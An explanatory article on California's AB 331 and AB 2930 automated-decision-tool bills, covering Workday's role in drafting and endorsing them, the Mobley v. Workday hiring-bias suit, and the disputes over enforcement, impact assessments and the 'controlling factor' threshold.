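# Workday and California's automated-decision bills AB 331 and AB 2930

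## Workday and the law on automated decisions

AB 331 and AB 2930 were bills in the California Legislature to regulate software that makes or heavily influences decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, credit and health care. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda, introduced AB 331 in 2023 and AB 2930 in February 2024. Neither became law. Workday, a California company that sells human-resources software with AI features, endorsed AB 2930, which it said it had helped develop, while most business lobbies opposed the bill. Workday withdrew its endorsement after legislators amended the bill. Labor and civil-rights groups generally wanted stronger rules than Workday did, and most trade associations wanted weaker ones or none.

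### Workday's products and customers

Workday, based in Pleasanton, near San Francisco, sells subscriptions to cloud software that organizations use to run their personnel and finance departments. Employers can use it to recruit, hire, pay and train workers. Workday reports more than 11,500 customer organizations, including over 65% of the Fortune 500, and more than 75 million users under contract in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US securities regulators. The company was already large when the Legislature was considering the two bills. According to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, a news article from spring 2024, its revenue was $6.2 billion in fiscal 2023, and more than half of the Fortune 500 used its software.

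Workday's hiring software uses AI in several features, including three at issue in a lawsuit against the company. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news report on the court filings, describes these three. Candidate Skills Match compares a resume with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to reconsider. Workday's lawyers stress that each customer decides whether to turn these features on and how to configure them. Workday also sells Paradox, a conversational system that takes applicants through the application process. It acquired Paradox in fiscal 2026, which ended on January 31, 2026.

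Other AI features are for current employees. Career Hub suggests skills and openings, Peakon Employee Voice analyzes survey answers, and Workday has announced AI agents to help with performance reviews. A law on employment decisions could therefore cover more than the recruiting tools, depending on how much a tool must influence a decision before the law applies. In a February press release, Workday (2026) reported 1.7 billion "AI actions" for the year, but that figure covers the whole platform, including accounting, and doesn't measure how many applicants its software scores.

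### The duties of developers and deployers

Suppose a vendor sells an employer a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 1 to 100, and the employer uses the scores in choosing whom to hire. That choice is a "consequential decision", meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to work, housing, credit or the like. The tool is an "automated decision tool", or ADT, if the score weighs heavily enough in the choice. The required weight was disputed. AB 2930 at first covered only tools that were a "controlling factor" in a decision, and later those that were a "substantial factor".

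The vendor is the tool's "developer" and the employer is its "deployer". An employer can be both, for example if it builds its own scoring tool or substantially modifies a general AI system to rank applicants. Workday, which has over 21,000 employees, would also be a deployer if it used such a tool on its own applicants.

The main source for what each party would have had to do is *AB 2930* (2024), an analysis that staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on April 16, 2024. It covers the bill as introduced and the amendments Bauer-Kahan offered at that hearing. AB 331 was substantially similar but differed in enforcement.

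Both the vendor and the employer would have had to complete an **impact assessment** by January 1, 2026, repeat it every year, and do a new one after any update that materially changed the tool's use or outcome. The assessment is a written evaluation of the tool. For the scoring tool it would set out:

- the tool's purpose, what the score means and how it feeds into the hiring decision;
- the kinds of personal data that the tool processes;
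- any difference between the employer's use and the use the vendor intended, for instance if the vendor built the score for call-center jobs and the employer applied it to managers;
- possible adverse effects by race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits;
- the employer's safeguards, and the part that a human being plays in using or monitoring the tool.

Each company would write its own assessment and would not need an independent audit. Companies would keep the results for five years (two before the April amendments) and give them to the state's Civil Rights Department within seven days of a request. Employers with fewer than 25 workers would be exempt unless their tool affected more than 999 people a year.

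The vendor also had to give the employer documentation on the tool's intended uses and known limitations, the data behind it, and how the vendor had tested it, but could leave out trade secrets. An employer that buys a score usually cannot see how the software arrives at it, and would have trouble completing its own assessment without the vendor's help.

Both the vendor and the employer would also need a **governance program**, with reasonable administrative and technical safeguards against "algorithmic discrimination". The April 2024 text defined this as unjustified differential treatment or impacts that disfavor people because of a protected trait and to which an ADT contributes. The vendor might test the score for gaps between groups before each release, while the employer might compare the scores with its actual hires. Each company would have to put at least one employee in charge and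 promptly investigate any good-faith concern from that employee that it was out of compliance.

Only the employer, not the vendor, had to notify applicants individually. Before or when the tool scored an application, the employer had to tell the applicant that an ADT would make the decision or factor into it. The April amendments required the notice to include enough information for the applicant to request an alternative. Both companies had to publish the types of ADTs they used or sold and how they managed the risk of discrimination.

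The employer also had to provide the opt-out, which was narrow. An applicant could ask for a different process only if the decision rested solely on the tool's output, and the employer had to agree only if this was technically feasible. For example, an applicant could ask for another process if the software rejected everyone who scored below 50 and no recruiter looked at those applications, but not if a recruiter read the applications and had real discretion over them. The vendor had no opt-out duty, but its customers would presumably want a product that let them exclude an applicant from scoring.

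AB 2930 would also have barred employers from using an ADT that contributed to algorithmic discrimination, and the April amendments would have barred developers from offering an ADT that resulted in such discrimination. Public lawyers, from the Attorney General to city attorneys, could have sued for up to $25,000 per violation involving discrimination, after giving the company 45 days to fix the problem. A company that failed to hand over an impact assessment would have faced a separate penalty of up to $10,000. AB 2930 did not give applicants the right to sue, whereas AB 331 would have let them sue deployers.

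### What a vendor might gain or lose

Workday dates its policy work on AI to 2019, though only in general terms. Jarrell Cook, who handled its state and local government affairs, said in the announcement of AB 2930 that "Workday has been laying the groundwork for smart AI safeguards" since that year. Contra Costa News carried the announcement in February 2024. Workday staff have been more specific about later years. Chandler Morse, a vice president, told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that the company was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. Cook told Washington state legislators that December that it had also talked with federal lawmakers and promoted its approach abroad.

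Workday's representatives have given two main reasons for wanting legislation: trust and uniformity. In its letter supporting AB 2930, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, Workday called a "wait and see" approach unworkable and asked for guardrails to close the "AI trust gap". Morse urged Maryland legislators to settle on a common model, and The Record reported that he had been pressing states to harmonize their bills. Uniform laws would help a vendor that sells much the same product to employers across the country, because one assessment and one set of documents could serve customers in every state.

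A further reason, inferred from decent evidence, is that Workday probably already does much of what AB 2930 would have required. A spokesperson defended impact assessments to The Record as a "tried and tested tool", and another told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that the company rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. In its 2026 annual report, Workday lists the capacity to use AI responsibly among the principal factors on which it competes, and says it competes favorably. If Workday already does this work, a legal duty to assess and document AI tools would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Microsoft, which also supported AB 2930, came close to making this argument when it wrote to the committee that "not all organizations will adopt responsible practices voluntarily". It may also have helped that the duties owed directly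 to applicants fell on Workday's customers.

Workday's concerns about the legislation are also largely inferred. Its annual report lists the legal environment for AI and adverse litigation among its business risks, but only in general terms. The structure of AB 2930 suggests three more specific concerns.

The first is the size of the potential penalty. A vendor supplies the same tool to many employers, so a single flaw can recur at all of them. If a court treated each affected applicant as a separate violation, penalties for 1,000 applicants could reach $25 million. Under the April amendments, these penalties would have been in addition to those under other civil-rights laws.

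A ban on offering a discriminatory tool would also hurt a vendor more than a ban on using one would hurt an employer. The employer could go back to reading applications by hand, while the vendor would lose the product's California market and perhaps the confidence of customers elsewhere.

The remaining concern is disclosure, because an honest impact assessment records how a tool might discriminate, and under the April amendments the Civil Rights Department could pass it to a public prosecutor for use in a lawsuit. The business associations that opposed the bill said they feared assessments would become "fodder for litigation" and asked for an exemption from the state's public-records law. Workday's lawyers very likely considered the same risk, since the company was already defending a discrimination suit.

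### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in February 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success; one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday denies the claims, and its spokesperson told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions or consider protected traits. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. On July 12, 2024, while AB 2930 was pending, she allowed the central part of the new complaint to proceed. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), holds that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer has delegated to it a traditional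 function such as rejecting applicants. Workday had argued that legislators should fix any gap in the law, and Lin answered that Congress had already covered it with the word "agent". She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent. She ruled only on whether the allegations were plausible, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a nationwide group. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). That July she extended the group to applicants screened with HiredScore, a product line Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights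 Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A further ruling in 2026 left most of the claims standing. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those who joined. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

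### How a California bill becomes law

A bill must pass both houses of the Legislature, the Assembly and the Senate. One or more policy committees in the house where it began first consider its substance and often amend it. AB 2930 went first to the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which Bauer-Kahan herself chaired, and then to the Judiciary Committee.

A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee. Its formal task is to weigh the cost, but it can also "hold" a bill, which usually ends its chances for the year without a vote of the full house. AB 331 ended this way in 2023, after both policy committees had passed it. A bill that gets through goes to a vote of the full house and then to the second house, where other committees repeat the process. If the second house changes the text, the first house must agree before the bill goes to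 the governor to sign or veto.

Companies, unions and advocacy groups take part by sending letters to the committees, whose staff list each organization's position at the end of the bill analysis. An organization usually registers support or opposition, but it can also register "support if amended", which means it will not support the bill until the author makes the changes it asks for. The April 2024 analysis lists Workday under support, the union SEIU California under support if amended, and the California Chamber of Commerce under opposition. A position is not binding and applies only to the text as it stood when the organization took it. An organization that dislikes a later amendment can change its position at the next hearing or withdraw it.

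## AB 331 in 2023

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 331 on January 30, 2023. This version stated the Legislature's intent to enact an "Artificial Intelligence Act" based on four principles, but imposed no duties. She added the full text on March 16. Two Assembly policy committees passed the bill in April, each by 8 votes to 3, and the Appropriations Committee stopped it on May 18. CalMatters' bill page, *AB 331* (2023), has the bill's versions, votes and committee analyses.

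### What the bill took from the White House

The four principles came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in October 2022. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in their analysis *AB 331* (2023), matched each principle to parts of the bill:

- **Safe and effective systems:** the yearly impact assessments, all of which companies would have to send to the Civil Rights Department.
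- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination:** the governance programs and the ban on discriminatory use.
- **Notice and explanation:** the deployer's notice to the people affected.
- **Human alternatives:** the narrow opt-out from decisions that a tool made alone.

The Blueprint has a fifth principle, data privacy, which Bauer-Kahan left out. Committee staff noted that California had already legislated extensively on it.

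AB 331 was much narrower than the Blueprint. The White House paper called for developers to consult the public while designing and maintaining a system, and to keep monitoring and recalibrating it once it was in use. AB 331 required no public consultation, and its main check was the company's own yearly assessment. The Blueprint also covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights or access to important services, while AB 331 covered only tools that made a decision or were a "controlling factor" in it.

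Amendments on March 30 extended the bill to state and local agencies and widened the impact assessment. The California Legislature's *Automated decision tools* (2023), the March 16 text, had required the assessment to consider adverse effects only by sex, race and ethnicity. The amended list included age and disability, two of the three grounds on which Derek Mobley was already suing Workday.

### Who could sue, and over what

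The main dispute was over the private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only public authorities, sue over a violation. The March 16 text gave this right to anyone, and the Judiciary Committee's amendments narrowed it a month later. The California Legislature's *AB-331 Automated decision tools* (2023) is the text as amended on April 19.

| | March 16 text | April 19 text |
|---|---|---|
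| Private lawsuits | Anyone, against a developer or deployer, over any violation | A person whom discrimination had actually harmed, against a deployer |
| Lawsuits by public attorneys | None | Attorney General and local public attorneys, against a developer or deployer, over any violation |
| Compensatory damages | Available to anyone who won a suit | Available only in private suits over discrimination |
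| Fine for not submitting an assessment | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 for each day of using the tool |

Under both texts, private lawsuits could not begin until 2026, a year after the first assessments were due. The April text set no starting date for public attorneys.

The March text would have let a job applicant sue a vendor for failing to send an assessment to the Civil Rights Department, even if the applicant had never encountered the vendor's software. Judiciary Committee staff thought this went too far. They asked how an individual would know an assessment was missing, and concluded that public attorneys were better placed to enforce the bill's paperwork duties.

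Staff also found the ban on discrimination hard to apply. The March text barred deployers from using a tool "in a manner that contributes to" discrimination, and staff could not see how a plaintiff would prove the "manner" or how a defendant would disprove the contribution. Bauer-Kahan agreed to change the test to whether the tool "results in" discrimination. The plaintiff would have to prove that result and actual harm from it. Staff explained that the harm requirement was meant to exclude people who tried a tool only to show that it was biased.

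Staff used an example to defend the bill's remaining private right of action. Juan Soto and John Smith send an employer nearly identical resumes, and the employer rejects Soto because of his name. Soto may already be able to sue under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. If screening software rejects him instead, the employer might try to blame the software, and AB 331 would have barred that defense. Staff conceded that existing civil-rights law arguably covered the software case too.

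The April text allowed private suits only against deployers, although its official summary still referred to a "deployer or developer". Its ban on discriminatory use also applied only to deployers. Workday could therefore have faced private suits under AB 331 as an employer using an automated decision tool, but not as the company that sold it. Public attorneys could still have sued it as a developer for court orders and legal fees, but not for damages. The daily fine was perhaps the larger financial risk, since a tool in use for a full year without a submitted assessment could have cost its developer up to $3.65 million.

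The March text would have stopped cities and counties from making their own rules on impact assessments and governance programs. Staff thought the Legislature should encourage local experiments, and Bauer-Kahan removed the clause in a Judiciary amendment. The change probably went against the interests of vendors such as Workday, which later told legislators in other states that it wanted uniform rules.

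### The business coalition and the right to cure

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of 19 trade associations against the bill. In a letter, they endorsed the goal of reducing bias but called a private right of action "simply not feasible" for a developing technology, as Politico's Eric He (2024) reported in *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again*.

The coalition's most concrete complaint was that the bill didn't make clear how many violations a mistake would count as. If a company completed an assessment but inadvertently left out one possible adverse effect, that might be no violation, one violation, or one for every person the tool had affected. In response, Privacy Committee staff suggested that Bauer-Kahan define a violation more closely, but the April 19 text did so only for missing assessments, counting each day as a separate violation.

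The Chamber also called the bill's right to cure "inadequate and illusory". A right to cure gives a company time to fix a violation before it faces a penalty, and AB 331 allowed 45 days. The Chamber objected that fixing the violation protected a company only from an injunction, a court order to stop or change what it was doing, and not from damages or the Civil Rights Department's fines. To qualify, the company also had to state in writing that no further violations would occur, which the Chamber considered an unrealistic promise for a complex and changing technology.

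The Judiciary amendments only partly addressed these complaints. They removed damages from suits where the right to cure applied and let a company use the right again for a repeated violation. But the company now had to make its promise under penalty of perjury, and the new private suits over discrimination carried no right to cure. The Chamber had the stronger argument about the promise, because a company can certify that it has fixed a known fault but can hardly guarantee that no later version of its software will break the law.

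Other objections concerned how the bill would work in practice:

- A hospital could not always notify a patient before using a tool in an emergency room.
- Employers and other deployers might not understand a vendor's technology well enough to assess it.
- Members of the public might obtain the assessments through records requests.
- At least five bills and two state agencies were already dealing with automated decisions or related questions, and their rules might conflict.

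The California Apartment Association wanted its whole industry excluded. It argued that landlords rely on credit and eviction reports and would have no objective way to judge an applicant who opted out. Bauer-Kahan later told Politico that many callers that year had asked her, "Why don't you just exempt my industry?"

Not all of the coalition's members opposed every form of enforcement. Jaime Huff of the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that works on litigation policy, told Capitol Weekly for its article *AB 331* that enforcement by the attorney general would be fine because it is not for profit. Huff worried that private suits would become a way to make a living at consumers' expense. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replied that a bill without strong enforcement is "just a lot of pretty words", and that private suits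 are often stripped out of bills because of opposition from companies that don't want individuals to be able to pursue their rights.

Huff's position assumes that public attorneys would bring enough cases, or at least choose them better than private plaintiffs would. The April text kept a private right of action but still gave Tsukayama's side some reason for concern, because an applicant could sue over discrimination but not over a missing notice. Without the notice, an applicant might not know that software had played any part in the rejection. Bauer-Kahan told Capitol Weekly that she wanted the bill to have teeth but that the means were open to negotiation.

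### Supporters and opponents

Five organizations had registered support by the Judiciary hearing on April 18: the California-Hawaii State Conference of the NAACP, Oakland Privacy, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Israeli-American Civic Action Network and the Santa Monica Democratic Club. The NAACP conference cited a study of a hospital algorithm that used past health spending as a measure of medical need. Less had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm wrongly rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. The Israeli-American group feared that lending tools might penalize Jewish immigrants for the neighborhoods they lived in.

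The California Nurses Association registered "concern", a position short of opposition. CalMatters lists the association as "Against", but the same list includes "Concern" as the name of an organization, so the "Against" label is very likely a processing error. The association was the only union on the list. Labor groups took a much larger part in the debate over AB 2930.

The 19 associations that opposed AB 331 represented banks, credit unions, landlords, retailers, grocers, manufacturers and technology companies. The technology groups included TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association. The California Association of Realtors opposed the bill unless Bauer-Kahan amended it. CalMatters also lists several groups that opposed it at the April 18 hearing, such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

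### Held in Appropriations

The bill reached the Appropriations Committee with a high estimated cost. The Civil Rights Department estimated that it would need 45 to 60 permanent employees, at $17 million to $20 million a year, to receive impact assessments and to assess and collect fines. It warned that the figure was somewhat speculative because it didn't know how many companies would file. Committee staff expected revenue from fines to offset some of the cost but could not say how much. They also expected a much smaller cost for courts and jails because the bill's new perjury clause expanded the crime of perjury.

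On May 17 the committee placed AB 331 on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it decides on together. It held the bill the next day without a recorded vote. The bill formally died on January 31, 2024, when it missed a constitutional deadline.

Bloomberg Law, in *Key California Lawmaker Unveils AI Anti-Discrimination Measure* (2024), attributed the bill's failure to concerns about the state budget and opposition from technology groups. The two are hard to separate because the committee did not have to choose between them. But the bill's cost depended heavily on its requirement that every developer and deployer file every assessment. Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 would require companies to hand over assessments only when the department asked.

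### Workday's position on AB 331

The best evidence that Workday supported AB 331 is an April 2024 Politico article, which reported that AB 2930 "once again" had Workday's support. The article also noted that Microsoft had taken no position on the 2023 bill. The reporter had evidently looked into what individual companies did that year, so the wording was probably deliberate. But the article doesn't describe what form Workday's support took, when the company gave it, or whether it extended to private lawsuits.

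The legislative record neither confirms nor contradicts Politico's report. Workday does not appear in either April policy-committee analysis, the May fiscal analysis, or CalMatters' longer list of positions. Its absence is only weak evidence that it didn't support the bill, because none of these lists includes any individual company. But Workday registered its support for AB 2930 a year later, so it knew how to register a position and apparently chose not to in 2023.

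No published letter, testimony or company post by Workday on AB 331 has been found. The April press release from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan’s AB 331 Regulating Automated Decision Tools Passes Committee*, credits President Biden's "AI bill of rights" and does not mention Workday. Privacy Committee staff called the bill "author-sponsored", meaning that no outside organization had formally put it forward. Workday could still have given informal advice on the text, but there is no direct evidence that it did. California requires companies to report which bills they lobby on. These reports could show that Workday lobbied on AB 331, but companies don't have to state which side they took.

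A shareholder proposal, which its sponsor later withdrew, hints that Workday objected to private lawsuits. Listed in an investor network's database as PRI's *Worker Driven Social Responsibility Impact Report at Workday, Inc*, it alleges that Workday "reportedly has lobbied at the state level to remove private right of action", and cites Bloomberg Law's article on the introduction of AB 2930. The proposal is not strong evidence, because it doesn't name the state or the bill and was meant to press Workday for more disclosure. The allegation would fit with Workday's endorsement of AB 2930, which had no private right of action. But Politico traced the removal of that right to the business coalition's letter, and the coalition had asked for it openly.

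Workday therefore probably supported at least the general approach of AB 331, though informally. It is unknown whether it supported the March version, which would have let anyone sue a vendor.

It is also unclear whether Workday belonged to TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association or any other association that opposed the bill, though no evidence has emerged that it did. According to the shareholder proposal, which dates from 2024 or later, the company lists memberships in the Business Roundtable and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and supports the Bay Area Council and the Future of Privacy Forum. None of these four registered a position on AB 331, and the U.S. Chamber is separate from the California Chamber, which led the opposition. Workday's memberships may have been different in April 2023. The company also does not disclose its payments to trade associations, according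 to the proposal, so it is not possible to check whether it helped fund the campaign against a bill that it reportedly supported.

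## Workday's draft bill and its endorsement of AB 2930

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 on February 15, 2024, two weeks after AB 331 formally died. Workday, which had apparently made no public statement on AB 331, endorsed the new bill the same day. In Bauer-Kahan's announcement, which Contra Costa News reprinted, the company said it "enthusiastically" endorsed AB 2930 and was "pleased to have contributed to its development", but it did not say what it had contributed.

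Accounts differ on who at Workday said this. The Contra Costa News reprint names Jarrell Cook, but The Record and Politico's He, who linked to the official release, both credit Chandler Morse. In April, DanvilleSanRamon's *Bauer-Kahan advances legislation to regulate AI* (2024) also credited Morse with part of the quotation. The official release therefore probably names Morse, and Contra Costa News may have received an earlier copy. Both men represented Workday, so the discrepancy doesn't change the company's position.

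Workday also wrote to the Assembly privacy committee, calling the bill "pragmatic" and arguing for a limited law. It wrote that bills trying to settle every question about AI at once too often "collapse under their own weight". AB 2930 dealt mainly with discrimination, and Workday presented that as a strength.

Microsoft, which had taken no position on AB 331, supported AB 2930 from the start. In its letter, the company endorsed impact assessments and asked for rules that focus on the riskiest uses of AI and are compatible across countries. Bauer-Kahan told Politico that Microsoft's support "takes some of the wind out of the sails of opposition".

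### What changed from AB 331

AB 2930 kept most of AB 331's structure. The main differences, as introduced, were:

- Private lawsuits were gone, and only public authorities could enforce the bill.
- Public attorneys could seek civil penalties for discrimination, not only court orders and legal fees.
- Companies had to give the Civil Rights Department an impact assessment only on request. AB 331 had required every assessment within 60 days of its completion.
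- The department could investigate complaints of algorithmic discrimination, but could no longer share assessments with other state bodies.
- A company that fixed a violation no longer had to promise that there would be no others.
- The first assessments were due a year later than under AB 331.
- The bill covered software that assigns tasks to workers only if the assignments limited, segregated or classified employees. The March 2023 text of AB 331 had covered all automated task allocation.

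He reported that the business coalition had suggested some of these changes in its 2023 letter against AB 331. The most important change was the removal of private suits, which helped Workday's customers more than Workday because AB 331 had eventually allowed them only against deployers. AB 2930's new civil penalty applied to vendors too.

Staff of the California Legislature's privacy committee questioned the limit on sharing assessments. They wrote that it was "unclear" how public prosecutors were meant to support a discrimination claim without the assessments.

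### The confidential draft and its spread

In spring 2024 The Record reported that it had obtained a Workday model bill, marked confidential, which some state legislators and their aides had apparently shared widely. It found that bills from six states contained language closely resembling central parts of the draft: New York and Washington (both dated January 8), Connecticut and Rhode Island (February 7), Illinois (February 8) and California (February 15).

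The evidence that Workday influenced these bills is strongest in Connecticut, where Senator James Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Parts of his bill matched the model almost word for word. Maroney also convened a working group of legislators from many states, and a Workday executive presented the company's approach to the group on March 1. In Washington, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill and had spoken to a California legislator who was carrying a similar bill.

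Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois. This could well be true even if the bills there contain language from Workday's draft, because legislators copy from one another and the draft was already circulating among them.

A later computer comparison mostly supports The Record's findings. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) searched 1,804 state and federal bills on AI from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. They counted a bill as highly similar to the Workday draft if at least ten of the draft's sentences had a close match in the bill. Nine bills met this threshold: three from Illinois, two from California, and one each from New York, Washington, Rhode Island and Oklahoma. Connecticut's bill did not, even though its sponsor is the legislator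 who acknowledged receiving the draft, which shows how much the result depends on the measure.

*Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), a guide from the Communications Workers of America, a labor union, gives a higher count. It warns the union's activists about "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states, citing a 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that had criticized the Workday draft. The list adds Colorado, Georgia, Virginia and Vermont to the states already mentioned, but doesn't identify the bills or explain why they qualify. The guide also recommends a Colorado law, SB 24-205, as an example of good legislation. The 11 probably include bills that share Workday's general approach but little of its wording.

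Pham and colleagues found that close matches peaked at five in 2024, with only one in the first months of 2025. They suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the decline. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test with so few bills, and the ACLU was itself among the draft's critics.

### Who borrowed from whom

The Record describes the key line in the six bills as "borrowed from Workday's template", which is doubtful for California. The March 16, 2023 text of AB 331 already defined an automated decision tool as one "specifically developed and marketed to" make a consequential decision or be "a controlling factor" in it. AB 2930 repeated that definition 11 months later, so Bauer-Kahan could have taken it from her own earlier bill.

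The resemblance has at least three possible explanations. Workday could have adapted AB 331 into a model for other states, it could have suggested the wording to Bauer-Kahan before March 2023, or both could have used an older text.

The public timeline slightly favors the first explanation. In April 2023, Bloomberg Law's *California Seeks to Be First to Regulate Business Use of AI* described AB 331 as one of the few U.S. bills that would require private companies to assess such tools. Bloomberg Law later reported that the bill had inspired similar measures in other states. The earliest detailed account of Workday promoting a common model is Morse's testimony in Maryland in October 2023, seven months after the full text of AB 331 appeared. Morse also urged legislators elsewhere to follow Bauer-Kahan's lead.

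This evidence doesn't rule out earlier help from Workday, which says its policy work began in 2019 and reportedly supported AB 331. The Record gives no date for the draft, and a date before March 2023 would considerably change this assessment. Pham and colleagues measured only similarity, so their results can't show which text came first. But three of their nine matches are bills from 2023, very likely including AB 331, so much of the language was public well before The Record obtained the draft.

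Workday's draft differed from AB 331 on lawsuits. Cody Venzke of the ACLU told The Record that the draft did not let workers sue if AI harmed them. AB 2930 was closer to Workday's draft than to AB 331 here, but the business coalition had also asked for that change, so the similarity doesn't establish that Workday caused it.

### "Controlling factor" and the recruiter's decision

Suppose a tool gives an applicant 48 out of 100, and a recruiter reads the score alongside the resume and rejects the applicant. If the score was not a controlling factor, the tool is not an ADT and the bill imposes no duties on the employer or the vendor.

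Bauer-Kahan introduced both bills without defining the term. In April 2023, staff of the California Legislature's privacy committee wrote that the tool's output "must ultimately determine the decision", so that a significantly different output would have led to a different result. The tool seems to meet the second part of this reading if the recruiter would have interviewed the applicant had the applicant scored 80. The employer could still argue that the recruiter, not the score, determined the outcome.

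The staff gave a looser example. They thought a credit score would qualify if it "could outweigh all other factors" in a home loan decision, so a tool might be covered even if the score did not settle every case. Staff considered the lack of a definition useful because it kept the term flexible, but it also let employers choose the narrower reading.

Critics thought employers would avoid the law by saying that their recruiters made the decisions. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that the wording "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation added that an employer's claim about who made the decisions would be much harder to challenge without independent audits. The employer would not have to tell applicants that it used the tool, so they could hardly dispute its exemption.

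The phrase "specifically developed and marketed to" gave vendors another way to avoid the law. A vendor could market its score as an aid to recruiters and argue that it had never sold the tool as a controlling factor. Workday's spokesperson has said that its products don't make hiring decisions, so the company might have supported a law that exempted many uses of its own software. Those uses could affect a very large number of people, since Workday's platform processes nearly one in four US job applications, according to a presentation by Laufer (2024), a senior policy manager at the company.

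Workday defended the threshold on principle. Its spokesperson told The Record that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which "an informed human is in the loop", uses the software's insights and remains accountable for the result. The distinction is reasonable, since a recruiter who studies an application and disagrees with the score is a safeguard. But if software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the ranking has eliminated the other 450 even though a human chooses whom to interview.

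At the April 2024 hearing, Bauer-Kahan replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor". Committee staff explained that the old term could exclude tools that influenced a decision without deciding it. Bauer-Kahan still wanted to leave out software whose role was too minor to alter the outcome. The April amendments did not define the new term, but by June 24 the bill defined it as an element of a decision-making process that is "capable of altering the outcome", according to a Senate committee analysis. The June text had also dropped the phrase about how a company developed and marketed the tool.

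The two thresholds would probably apply to the applicant score as follows:

| How the employer uses the score | Controlling factor, as staff read it in 2023 | Substantial factor, as defined by June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below 50 and nobody reads those applications | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter opens each application but always follows the score | Probably covered, but the employer could dispute it | Covered |
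| A recruiter weighs the score against experience and references | Unclear; covered if the score could outweigh the rest | Covered if the score could change the result |
| A recruiter sees the score only after deciding | Not covered | Not covered |

The new threshold largely closed the loophole that Scherer described, because an employer could no longer avoid the requirements by pointing to a recruiter who had the final say. It also made the law much broader. Many ordinary tools, such as an AI search that moves some resumes to the top of a list, are capable of altering who gets a job, and an employer would struggle to prove that a tool never could.

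### Impact assessments and independent audits

Critics also objected that companies would evaluate their own tools. Scherer contrasted the bill's impact assessments with an audit, which a "theoretically impartial third party" carries out. A vendor has a financial reason to find little wrong with its own product, and so does an employer that has already paid for it.

When The Record asked how the public could hold companies accountable without independent audits, Workday's spokesperson defended impact assessments and pointed out that the Attorney General and the Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance in California. Critics replied that public offices lack the time, and often the expertise, to police AI in every workplace.

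Companies that assess their own systems have a conflict of interest, and AB 2930 didn't require an independent auditor to check their assessments. Committee staff noted that developers and deployers know the most about their own systems, and an outside auditor would need much of the same information from them. That is a good argument for having companies write the assessments, but a law could also require an independent auditor to check them.

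Workday's reliance on public oversight was also optimistic. Committee staff had learned that the Civil Rights Department lacked the people and resources to hold the administrative hearings it would need to fine a company that withheld an assessment. The department could request assessments, but it would often need a complaint to know that a tool needed checking, and an applicant who received no notice would be unlikely to complain.

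### The positions on April 16

The Assembly privacy committee passed AB 2930 on April 16 by 8 votes to 3, the same margin as for AB 331 a year earlier. Three organizations had registered support, 16 would support the bill if Bauer-Kahan amended it, 28 opposed it, and one, Internet.works, opposed it unless amended. The table shows the main positions before the committee's amendments took effect.

| Position | Organization | Reason or request |
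|---|---|---|
| Support | Workday | A limited framework against discrimination, needed without delay |
| Support | Microsoft | Legal guardrails through impact assessments |
| Support | Secure Justice, an advocacy group | AI is already harming people without enough oversight |
| Support if amended | SEIU California, a labor union | The labor and civil-society coalition's five changes, described below |
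| Support if amended | TechEquity, an advocacy group | The same five changes |
| Support if amended | Center for Democracy and Technology | Criticized the threshold, gaps in notice and the lack of audits |
| Support if amended | BSA, a software trade group | No reasons in the committee's analysis |
| Oppose | California Chamber of Commerce | Rules should be cautious and precise because the technology is still developing |
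| Oppose | TechNet, a technology trade group | Duplicates rules that financial institutions already follow |
| Oppose | Electronic Frontier Foundation | One set of standards cannot suit so many kinds of decisions |

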